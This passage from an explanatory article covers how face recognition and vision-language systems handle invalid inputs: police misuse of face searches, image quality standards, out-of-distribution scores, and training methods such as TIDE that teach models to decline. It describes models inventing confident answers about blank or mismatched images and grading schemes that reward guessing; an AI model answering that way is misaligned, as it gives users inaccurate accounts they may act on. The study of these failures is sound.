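One of the eight did start with an invalid input. A bank investigator in Miami, looking into a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, sent police video of the wrong customer. The man in the video, Jason Vernau, had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. The software correctly identified him, and he spent three days in jail. Checking the time stamp on the transaction would have exposed the mistake. Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames the problems in the newspaper's report more on lax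 police work than on the software, and in Vernau's case this is clearly right.

The case of Christopher Gatlin is more mixed. After two men beat a security guard at a station near St. Louis, a detective searched with a blurry still of a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, and city policy warned that results were "nonscientific". The software returned several people, including Gatlin. Eight months after the attack, officers showed photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective urged him to think again and imagine the men in stocking caps. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The judge who threw out the identification called the detective "over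 zealous" to resolve the crime. When questioned in court, the lead detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

His answer suggests that trust in the software was not the whole problem. The judge's remark fits the idea that police want a result, but it is one person's impression. None of these studies or news reports measured how departments reward their officers.

The New York searches are stronger evidence of that pressure. When the first search found nothing, detectives edited or replaced the picture and tried again. People who simply trusted the machine would have accepted the first result. The detectives trusted it selectively, and the obvious reason is that a search with no results left their case unsolved.

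Mistakes can be hard to see for the people who make them. ZME Science reports that New York's police department does not track how often face recognition leads to mistaken arrests. Police and prosecutors elsewhere rarely disclose that they used it, and The Washington Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to. A defendant who doesn't know about the search cannot ask which picture the police submitted.

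## Can a system recognise an input it was not built for?

A system that could recognise an unsuitable input and stop would be more useful than one that attaches the same warning to every result. Developers have tried to build such a system by inspecting the file before the model runs, examining how the model responds, and comparing the image with the question. These methods work well on blank images, and often on images of an obviously different kind, but badly on images that closely resemble valid ones.

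### Checks before the model runs

An input gate is a separate check that decides whether an input may reach the main model. The simplest gates need no machine learning. A program can confirm that a file arrived, opens and contains an image. This would prevent many of the mirages that follow a failed upload, as long as the program counts the files that reached the model, not the ones the user selected.

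A gate can also catch an image with nothing in it. Miah and colleagues do this by measuring how much the brightness varies across the image, how much that variation differs from patch to patch, and how evenly the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail. A black rectangle has no variation, while random noise varies about equally everywhere. Their system caught almost every blank image in their test, but these were all plain black. A failed scan with a hospital's logo in the corner might be harder to catch.

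The next step is to check what kind of image it is. A maker of chest X-ray software could train a small classifier to separate chest X-rays from everything else, and a police vendor could train one to separate photographs of faces from drawings. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, can do a rough version of this without further training. It gives a picture and a text similar embeddings if the text fits the picture, so a developer can write several descriptions and see which is closest to the picture. Miah and colleagues use CLIP this way to estimate whether an image is medical.

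A gate like this can reject an input only if it falls outside the categories the gate accepts. A gate that accepts any medical image would let an abdominal scan into software for chest X-rays. Restricting it to chest X-rays would keep that scan out, but would still let in a chest X-ray from the wrong patient.

### Face image quality

Border agencies use a more developed check, face image quality software, which rates how useful a picture will be for automated recognition. A sharp, well-lit photograph can still rate poorly if the person's head is turned or their mouth is open, as the University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* points out.

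The international standard for these ratings, ISO/IEC (2025), includes one overall score and separate measures for the capture (such as sharpness, exposure and compression) and the person (such as whether the eyes are open and the head faces the camera). Germany's information security office, BSI, develops free software called OFIQ to take these measurements, according to its *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*. The EU's Entry/Exit System registers visitors at the border, and EU rules require its face images to meet the standard's guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *EU-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ*.

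NIST tests how well quality scores predict recognition failures. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) illustrates the method with eight probe images. Each shows the same person as its reference photograph, so all eight should match.

| Quality score | 97 | 94 | 74 | 68 | 57 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

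Three of the eight images fail, an error rate of 37.5%. Discarding the lowest-rated image reduces this to two in seven, or 29%. The next-lowest image would have matched, so discarding it too raises the rate to 33%. To remove every failure, the system would have to discard six images, three of which were usable.

The main test in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* compares photographs taken at the border with photographs like those in visa applications. NIST sets the matching threshold so that 15 accurate face recognition algorithms fail to match 1% of the pictures. If quality scores were perfect, discarding the lowest-rated 1% would remove every failure, but the scoring software sometimes gives good scores to pictures that fail. It is best at finding the least recognisable pictures.

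Progress has been slow. Some algorithms from 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. Face recognition has also become better at matching poor pictures. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, cites tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which poor scores did not always predict failures. A strict quality gate may therefore reject more usable pictures than it used to. It may also reject pictures of some groups more often than others. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) examined all the standard's measures for differences by age, gender and skin tone, and found that some need correction.

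These checks are more useful to a border officer, who can take another picture, than to a detective, who may have only one blurry still. According to its stated scope, the ISO/IEC standard is mainly for pictures taken with the person's consent or with authorisation. *Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, 2026) also lists motion blur, which is common in surveillance video, among the measures that OFIQ still lacks.

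A quality gate could encourage editing. The New York detectives edited photographs to replace closed eyes with open ones and turn faces towards the camera. Both edits would presumably raise a picture's quality score while making it worse evidence. The standard's introduction describes sending photographs to a server for assessment "while ensuring no image tampering occurs", so some other safeguard would have to prevent tampering.

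### Scores from a trained classifier

Gates check for problems that a developer anticipated. To catch other problems, researchers often look for signs that the main model itself is responding to something unusual.

A simple OOD score uses the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. If p_k is the probability of class k, the score is

1 − max p_k,

so an input counts as more unusual when the model is less confident. As explained earlier, softmax discards how high the raw scores were. The energy score keeps this information. For raw scores s₁ to s_K, it is

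E = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

The part after the minus sign, known as the log-sum-exp, is close to the highest raw score when one class is well ahead. Here are two inputs to a model that classifies cats and dogs:

| Raw scores for "cat" and "dog" | Confidence | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 99.3% | 6.01 | −6.01 |
| 2 and −3 | 99.3% | 2.01 | −2.01 |

Energy can separate the two inputs even though confidence cannot. If photographs of cats and dogs usually have an energy below −5, a threshold of −5 would flag the second input.

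The energy score can also miss unfamiliar inputs. An aeroplane with raw scores of 6 and 1 would pass as a typical cat. Very extreme inputs can look more normal than ordinary ones, because their raw scores can grow without limit. When the input in the earlier example is multiplied by α = 30, the log-sum-exp rises from 2.7 to 16.0, so the distorted input would appear far more normal than the original.

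Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding instead of the raw scores. The developer runs the training images through the classifier and records the average embedding μ_c of each class c. They also record a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The OOD score of a new input with embedding z is

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by the usual spread of the training images. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). The training images have a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 1 in the second. An input at (4, 0) then scores (4/2)² = 4, while an input at (0, 4) scores (4/1)² = 16. Both are four units from the average, but the input at (0, 4) scores higher because training images rarely differ that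 much in the second number.

### Density models

A density model learns from the training images, without labels, which images are likely. It assigns each new image x a probability density p(x), and a developer can refuse images whose density is low. However, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which density models assigned higher densities to OOD images than to images from the training distribution.

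One reason is that the most likely outcome can be very atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because vastly more sequences have roughly 60. A very plain image may resemble the run of heads. Each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the image's density is high, even though hardly any training image looks like it. A density model might therefore accept a black rectangle as normal.

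A density model also doesn't use any information about what OOD inputs look like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model of the normal inputs would rate an OOD input of 1 as more likely than a normal input of −1.5, because 1 is closer to 0.

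| Input | Density among normal inputs | Density among OOD inputs | OOD density ÷ normal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (normal) | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.007 |
| 1 (OOD) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |

Even a perfect model of the normal inputs assigns a higher likelihood to the OOD input than to the normal one. The ratio in the last column ranks them correctly. Over all possible pairs, the AUROC is about 0.86 for the perfect density model and 0.92 for the ratio. But a developer can calculate the ratio only if they know how the OOD inputs are distributed.

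A more accurate density model is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the embeddings of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that classifier scores have a similar flaw. Confidence and energy indicate whether the model is unsure which label to choose, and Mahalanobis distance indicates whether the embedding is far from those of the training images. The developer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data, and the answer can differ from what these scores suggest.

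A model can be unsure how to label a photograph even when it is the kind of input the model was built for. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC of the confidence-based scores fell to around 0.6.

The opposite mistake, accepting out-of-distribution (OOD) images as normal, was also common. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. Pictures of striped textures were especially hard, and the scores did about as well on them as guessing.

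Distance between embeddings fails to identify unfamiliar inputs when training did not require the classifier to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a model on photographs of cats, trucks and aeroplanes, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. To tell a cat from a truck, the model could rely on features such as fur and legs. Dogs have those too, and their embeddings almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

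They also measured how much of the problem comes from the embeddings. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled embeddings of both normal and OOD images, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. Even with these labels, which an ordinary detector lacks, the oracle could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from the normal images. With a much larger model trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest set was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

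No score can recover a difference that the embeddings don't contain. But Li and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they call this remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those embeddings. A linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better.

Detectors also lose accuracy because they don't isolate the parts of the embedding that matter. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others.

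Averaging over many plausible sets of weights can limit overconfidence far from the training data, but it does not solve this problem. As training data accumulates, the plausible models' predictions become more similar, so disagreement between them is less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on unlimited photographs of cats, trucks and aeroplanes would agree almost completely despite having learned nothing about dogs.

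### Replies to the criticism

The scores can still be useful despite these failures. The dog test was hard because cats and dogs look alike, and Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. A score that takes little compute and catches some unsuitable inputs may be worth using if the operator has no better check, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the input is valid.

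Developers may also be able to choose a better score for their model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best scores depend on how a classifier arranges its embeddings, for example how tightly each class clusters. They used eight measurements of this arrangement to predict a shortlist of good scores for a model, without any OOD images for it. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score. This method helps a developer use more of the information in the embeddings, but it can't add information that is missing from them.

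One approach is to train a gate to tell valid inputs from known wrong ones. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural solution but doubt that it is often practical. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

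Their doubt seems right for self-driving cars, which meet new objects all the time. It is less convincing for a system with a narrow purpose, where the same mistakes recur. A police vendor knows that officers may submit sketches, and a hospital can collect examples of blank scans and scans of the wrong body part. The oracle test even supports training such a gate, because the oracle was itself a classifier trained on known wrong inputs, and it consistently beat the best of the ordinary scores. The gate would still need other checks behind it for mistakes that nobody has collected. (Developers can also use such examples to train the main model.)

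### Accuracy does not predict detection

If detection depends on what a classifier has learned, a more accurate classifier might be better at it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* using 56 classifiers. All were ResNet-50 models trained on the same ImageNet images, but with different training methods. The researchers paired each classifier with each of 21 detection methods and tested every pair on eight sets of OOD images.

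Standard training gives this design an accuracy of 76.19%. Up to that level, more accurate models were generally better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Above it, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and across all the models it was close to zero (0.04). The decline was small, so a developer who improves a model's accuracy need not expect much worse detection, but cannot assume that detection will improve.

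A likely cause is that some modern training methods, such as blending two photographs into one training example, squeeze the embeddings closer together. This can help the classifier generalise, but it leaves less space between normal and OOD images.

No method was best for every model. The match between method and model explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of method or model alone. The kind of OOD image explained another 34%. Several leading methods did best or nearly best with the standard model, which their inventors had probably used to develop them. A vendor who chooses the top method from a published ranking may therefore get disappointing results with a model trained differently.

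Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the methods detect unusual images or merely difficult ones. The table gives average AUROC for confidence and for GRAM, a method that uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Comparison | Confidence | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images against images the model classified correctly | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| OOD images against images it misclassified | 0.68 | 0.90 |
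| Correctly classified against misclassified images | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A model's confidence score often fails to separate difficult but valid images from out-of-distribution ones. GRAM, another score, does separate them, but it is no better than guessing at finding the model's mistakes on normal images. A developer who wants to catch both unusual inputs and wrong answers may need two scores.

These results come from one network design, although a preliminary test with another design supported the main findings. The OOD images mostly showed things outside the model's list of classes, so the results provide little evidence about sketches of faces or photographs of the wrong person.

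### Does the image match the question?

Users can ask a vision-language model about almost any kind of image, so a gate that accepts only one kind won't work. Miah and colleagues built a detector that compares the image with the question and withholds the answer if they don't match.

The detector uses CLIP, which divides a picture into small patches and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the detector compares the patches with the question and averages the similarity of the ten that match best. If the picture contains what the question is about, this average should rise in the later layers. Half of the detector's total score is CLIP's final similarity between the whole picture and the question, and the rest comes from the later averages and the size of the rise. The detector treats the picture and question as a valid pair if the total passes a threshold.

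A fuller version adds the check for blank images, CLIP's estimate of whether the image is medical, and the vision-language model's own judgement of whether the image is related. A classifier trained on 4,000 labelled pairs combines these signals.

| Detector | Invalid pairs accepted | Valid pairs refused |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP comparison only | 10% | up to 36% |
| Fuller version, with the model that gave the best overall result | 9% | up to 21% |

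Without a detector, the 14 models answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid pairs, so either version prevents most mirages. But either version would also often deny users a proper answer. The figures for valid pairs are upper limits, calculated from the reported accuracy by assuming that every error other than a miss was a false refusal. They are probably not much too high, because most of the errors came from confusing related and unrelated images.

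The fuller version added only about 0.17 seconds, or roughly 6%, to the 2.7 seconds the model took to answer. The CLIP comparison can run before the main model, which avoids computing an answer that the system would only withhold.

Tracking the layers seems to add little. A threshold on CLIP's final similarity alone accepted about the same share of invalid pairs and was nearly as accurate overall. Miah and colleagues also replaced CLIP with another image-text model, SigLIP. Its final similarity, combined with the check for blank images, gave an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the layer-based score with the same check. A developer could therefore start with the simpler method.

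Miah and colleagues also asked a vision-language model the same question 11 times and measured how much the answers differed. This method had an AUROC of only 0.61. A model can produce the same false finding every time, so consistent answers are poor evidence that it was given the right image.

The detector is much weaker when the wrong image comes from the same field as the right one. For one set of chest X-ray questions, the layer-based score had an AUROC of 0.497 on such pairs, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since many of these questions fit any patient's X-ray. The fuller version did worse on kinds of input missing from its training, like the classifier that had seen cups but not hamsters. When trained without these X-ray questions, it accepted about a third of the invalid pairs.

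### Did the model use the image?

Another approach is to look inside the vision-language model for signs that it ignored the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, researchers put questions to two open models with and without the image. They labelled a model's reply to the real image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model's reply without the image stated that it needed one. They then trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict these labels from the numbers inside the model.

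A probe might succeed just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had another AI model reword each question four times and looked for rewordings that changed the label. The resulting pairs had the same image and almost the same question but opposite labels.

Probes trained on these pairs using the model's internal numbers from the run with the image were right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that used the difference between those numbers and the ones from a run without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the two runs.

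The researchers suspect there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model guesses from the wording of the question, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally. If that is right, removing guessable questions from the training data would reduce only the guessing. They have not tested this hypothesis by changing the model's internal numbers.

The probes would be hard to use in practice. They need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models do not usually give customers, and the more accurate kind needs a second run for every question. Even a perfect probe would only show whether the model had used the image. If a hospital system sent the wrong patient's X-ray and the model used it, the probe should not detect the mistake.

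### What the image cannot show

None of these methods would have stopped the New York search that used a photograph of Woody Harrelson, because they would all classify a sharp, genuine photograph of a face as normal. No analysis of Jason Vernau's face could have revealed that the bank investigator had sent police video of the wrong customer.

Software that detects edited images can help with some altered inputs. A clone stamp repeats part of the picture, and a mirrored half-face repeats the other half in reverse. Lips pasted from another photograph may differ from the surrounding skin in noise or compression. Yang notes that NIST separately evaluates software for detecting two people merged into one face. New York detectives made merged faces of this kind when they created "virtual probes".

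But a skilled editor can hide such traces, and an officer can accidentally destroy them by taking a screenshot or compressing the file. An edit detector would also have difficulty telling a harmless edit, such as brightening a dark picture, from one that matters, such as pasting in new eyes.

A provenance record, which documents where an image came from and how people have changed it, deals with the problem more directly. In a signed version, the camera computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can then add a signed entry for each change. C2PA, an industry standard for media files, works roughly like this. Anyone who receives the picture can check whether it matches its record and whether someone pasted in a pair of eyes.

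Many surveillance cameras do not create signed records, and copying or converting a file can remove them. A missing record is therefore a weak sign of tampering, and a system that refused every image without one would reject much genuine evidence. A signature also can't prove that the scene was real, since someone could photograph a sketch or a fake identity card with a camera that signs its pictures.

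Even a complete record is useful only if the system can compare it with what the input is supposed to be. A photograph of Harrelson at a film premiere could carry a valid signature and still be the wrong input, because the detectives were looking for a man filmed in a drugstore. To catch this, the search software would need a record of which camera should have taken the probe image, and when. A hospital can similarly compare the patient number attached to a scan with the one on the doctor's request. Neither check requires the software to interpret the picture. Miah and colleagues used simple records in the same way when they built their test, comparing file hashes or sample numbers to make sure that each mismatched image was not the right one.

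## How could a model be trained to refuse?

Checking the record of where a picture came from can prevent a mistake before the model runs, but many pictures have no such record. Developers can also train the model to refuse. They first have to decide how likely it must be that an input is invalid before refusing is better than answering, and then find examples that teach the model to tell valid inputs from invalid ones.

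### How sure should a system be?

Let q be the chance that an input is invalid. A system that answers makes a mistake if the input is invalid, so its expected cost is q × C_wrong answer. A system that refuses makes a mistake if the input is valid, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false refusal. Refusing is cheaper when

q × C_wrong answer > (1 − q) × C_false refusal,

which rearranges to

q > C_false refusal / (C_false refusal + C_wrong answer).

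If a false refusal costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the system should refuse any input with more than a 1% chance of being invalid. Only the ratio of the costs matters. (This simple version ignores wrong answers to valid inputs.)

The rule derives from one that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for a refusal, the classifier should answer only when its best label has more than a 1 − c chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 80%, answers "negative" when it is below 20%, and refuses in between. Among refusals, the version above penalizes only false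 ones, because the operator could not properly have used an answer about a sketch or a blank scan.

A 1% threshold produces many false refusals when invalid inputs are rare. Suppose that one probe image in 1,000 is invalid, and that a new image has a feature 20 times as common in invalid images as in valid ones. The odds that it is invalid rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%, so the system should refuse it. Yet about 50 of every 51 such images would be valid. The refusals are still worthwhile if the threshold correctly weighs the harm of accepting an invalid image against the harm of refusing a valid one, but operators who see mostly false refusals may look for ways around the check.

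The calculation also needs an accurate q. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system only estimates its confidence from data. For example, a network that is 99.3% confident that an aeroplane is a cat would pass almost any threshold.

### Outlier exposure

One way to make confidence more informative is to show the model some wrong inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned image classifiers on their usual labelled images together with outliers, images that fit none of the classes. Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is

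average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over outliers.

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the correct label y. The second, the outlier term, is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all K classes, and λ sets its weight (0.5 in the image experiments). For the cat-or-dog model that gave an aeroplane raw scores of 6 and 1, the outlier term is 2.51. Equal scores would lower it to 0.69, the minimum for two classes. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, which makes low confidence a better warning.

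Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifiers on kinds of OOD image that they had excluded from the training outliers. The table shows how well confidence worked as an OOD score before and after the extra training.

| Classifier's subject | AUROC | Normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.98 → 1.00 | 6.3% → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 → 0.98 | 34.9% → 9.5% |
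| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.73 → 0.88 | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Places (365 types of scene) | 0.67 → 0.91 | 63.5% → 28.2% |

The gains depended on the choice of outliers. A classifier trained with outliers made by adding noise to training images memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.88 to 0.90, while real, varied photographs raised it to 0.97. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all after that.

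The outliers used in training did not have to resemble the inputs the classifier would later receive. The house-number classifier was trained with ordinary photographs as outliers and could then detect emojis. But outliers that differ from the training data in some trivial way can teach the model to rely on that difference. In the text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the training text significantly improved detection. Adding a "none of these" class did not work as well as training the model to have low confidence on outliers.

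Later work found that this kind of training does not always carry over to new inputs, such as the hamsters that Li and colleagues' classifier did not reliably reject. Someone also has to find the outliers, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Photographs of everyday objects are easy to download, but a hospital would have to collect its own faulty scans.

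### Why ordinary training allows mirages

A vision-language model can refuse in words, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, explains why and proposes a remedy called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence).

Ordinary training shows the model an image V and a question Q, and raises the probability of the correct answer A. Consider the best possible model that reads the image and the best possible model that ignores it and relies on the question. The difference between their average losses is

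H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer. The difference is therefore the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the image always settles the answer. If the question is whether a chest X-ray is normal, and 99% are, a model that reads the X-rays can achieve an average log loss only 0.056 nats lower than one that ignores them and predicts from the base rate. If the question asks for the total on an invoice, and 1,000 amounts are equally likely, the difference is 6.9 nats, so training strongly favors using the image.

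Real questions vary in a similar way. The researchers gave five models questions from ten datasets, with and without the images. The images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only one point on a set of expert-level medical questions. (The small gain could also mean that the models read medical images badly.)

Even a model that reads invoices perfectly may invent a total for a blank page. Its training data had no blank pages, so the loss never depended on how it would respond to one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that such a model answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question, but the paper assumes this in its proof and does not establish that models work this way. If they do, that might explain why so many diagnoses in *MIRAGE* were alarming, since images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy.

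### Four versions of each question

TIDE adds the missing cases in two stages. Stage 1 trains the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into embeddings for the language model. For each question, the training software compares the question's embedding with those of five candidate images and adjusts the projector so that the correct image's embedding is the most similar. This stage does not use the answer to the question.

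Stage 2 trains a small set of additional weights in the language model. It uses 3,000 questions, each in four versions.

| Version | Example for a question about a chest X-ray | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | The right X-ray | The correct answer |
| Blank image | A black rectangle | That it can't answer because the image is blank |
| Wrong image, same field | Another patient's X-ray | That the image does not show what the question asks about |
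| Wrong image, other field | A scanned invoice | The same refusal |

The question is identical in all four versions, so its wording can't tell the model when to refuse.

The paper also proves a theorem in support of Stage 1, but for a different loss. That loss measures how much an image v helps with the correct answer a, compared with a blank image:

A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank).

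It then compares the correct image v₀ with four wrong ones:

−log [exp A(v₀) / Σ exp A(v_k)].

A model that ignores the image gives all five the same value, so its loss is log 5, or about 1.61. A model that reads the image can get a lower loss, so if developers add this loss to the usual one, ignoring the image is no longer optimal, as long as images carry some information about the answers.

The theorem probably does not explain why TIDE works. Stage 1 compares images with the question and does not use the answer, so the theorem does not cover it, as the paper acknowledges. In an earlier study, the researchers trained a model with the theorem's loss, and its mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The blank-image term is the same for all five candidates and cancels out, so this loss does not teach the model what to write when the image is missing.

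### Results and false refusals

The researchers applied TIDE to ten models, training three of them more than once with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. They tested each on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. The mirage rate, the share of invalid images that a model answered about as if they were valid, fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Here are the averages over four seeds of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

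| Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered about a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answered about a wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answered about a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refused a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field were the hardest for every configuration, as they were for Miah and colleagues' detector.

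False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four seeds, and the seeds with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. The lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that refused 44.3% of valid images. Another run of the same model had a mirage rate of 13.5% and refused 6.2% of valid images. If a mirage counts as 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the first run is better only when more than about 3.5% of images are invalid. A hospital whose uploads fail less often than that would do better with the second run.

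Developers can shift the balance between false refusals and mirages after training. In one model, lowering the probability of a refusal's first token cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

Several checks suggest that the improvement is real. The automated judge overestimated mirages, but when people labelled a sample of one model's replies, the estimated rate still fell from 39.4% to 11.8%. Training on nine of the ten datasets and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn, gave an average mirage rate of 9.0%, close to the 8.5% with all ten included. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. These tests used new questions and images but the same kinds of invalid input, so they provide little evidence about other kinds, such as a scan with pasted-in features.

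TIDE also made one model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Telling the untrained model to answer directly, without explanation, doubled its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After training, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This could matter for software that requires answers in a strict format.

A separate gate can do nearly as well as training for some models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a gate based on SigLIP had the same 6.0% mirage rate as TIDE and slightly fewer false refusals (25.8% against 29.2%). But TIDE answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the gated model, because a gate can only discard answers. Training had a clearer advantage for models that invent more to begin with. At the same rate of false refusals, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in nine of 13 comparable configurations, and the gate had the lower rate in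 one. *Dr. No* (2026) changes a model's internal features while it runs instead of retraining it. This improved refusals most when the image didn't match the question or the listed options didn't include the right answer.

### Which examples mattered

The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using Stage 2 alone with different sets of examples. The table shows how often the model answered about each kind of image and how often it refused valid images.

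| Training examples | Blank | Same field | Other field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and wrong, same field | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and wrong, other field | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
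| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on valid images alone made the model much worse at refusing invalid ones, even though its accuracy on valid images rose. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own carefully cleaned scans could therefore increase mirages without noticing. Adding blank images to the training data taught the model to reject only blank images. Training on wrong images from the same field also helped the model reject wrong images from other fields, and this worked better than training on images from other fields to help it reject those from the same field.

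The last row tests whether a model only needs practice at refusing. The researchers kept the real images and added questions that can't be answered from any picture, such as when it was taken. The model still answered questions about most of the invalid images, and two further seeds gave similar results. It had presumably learned to recognise unanswerable questions, which is little help when the question is reasonable but the image is invalid.

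Picking the wrong images at random from the training set gave almost the same results as using all four versions. This is encouraging for developers, because random mismatches are easy to make.

How much Stage 1 adds is less clear. In the earlier study, which left wrong images from other fields out of Stage 2, the mirage rate was 9.7% with Stage 2 alone and 9.4% with both stages. On MMStar the rates were 7.3% and 5.2%. The comparison of ten models did not include Stage 2 alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went back to answering about wrong images when Stage 1 came after Stage 2, so developers should check refusals again after any later training.

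### Rewards for "I don't know"

TIDE gives a model refusals to imitate. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to refuse then depends on how the grader scores "I don't know".

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is more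 than zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

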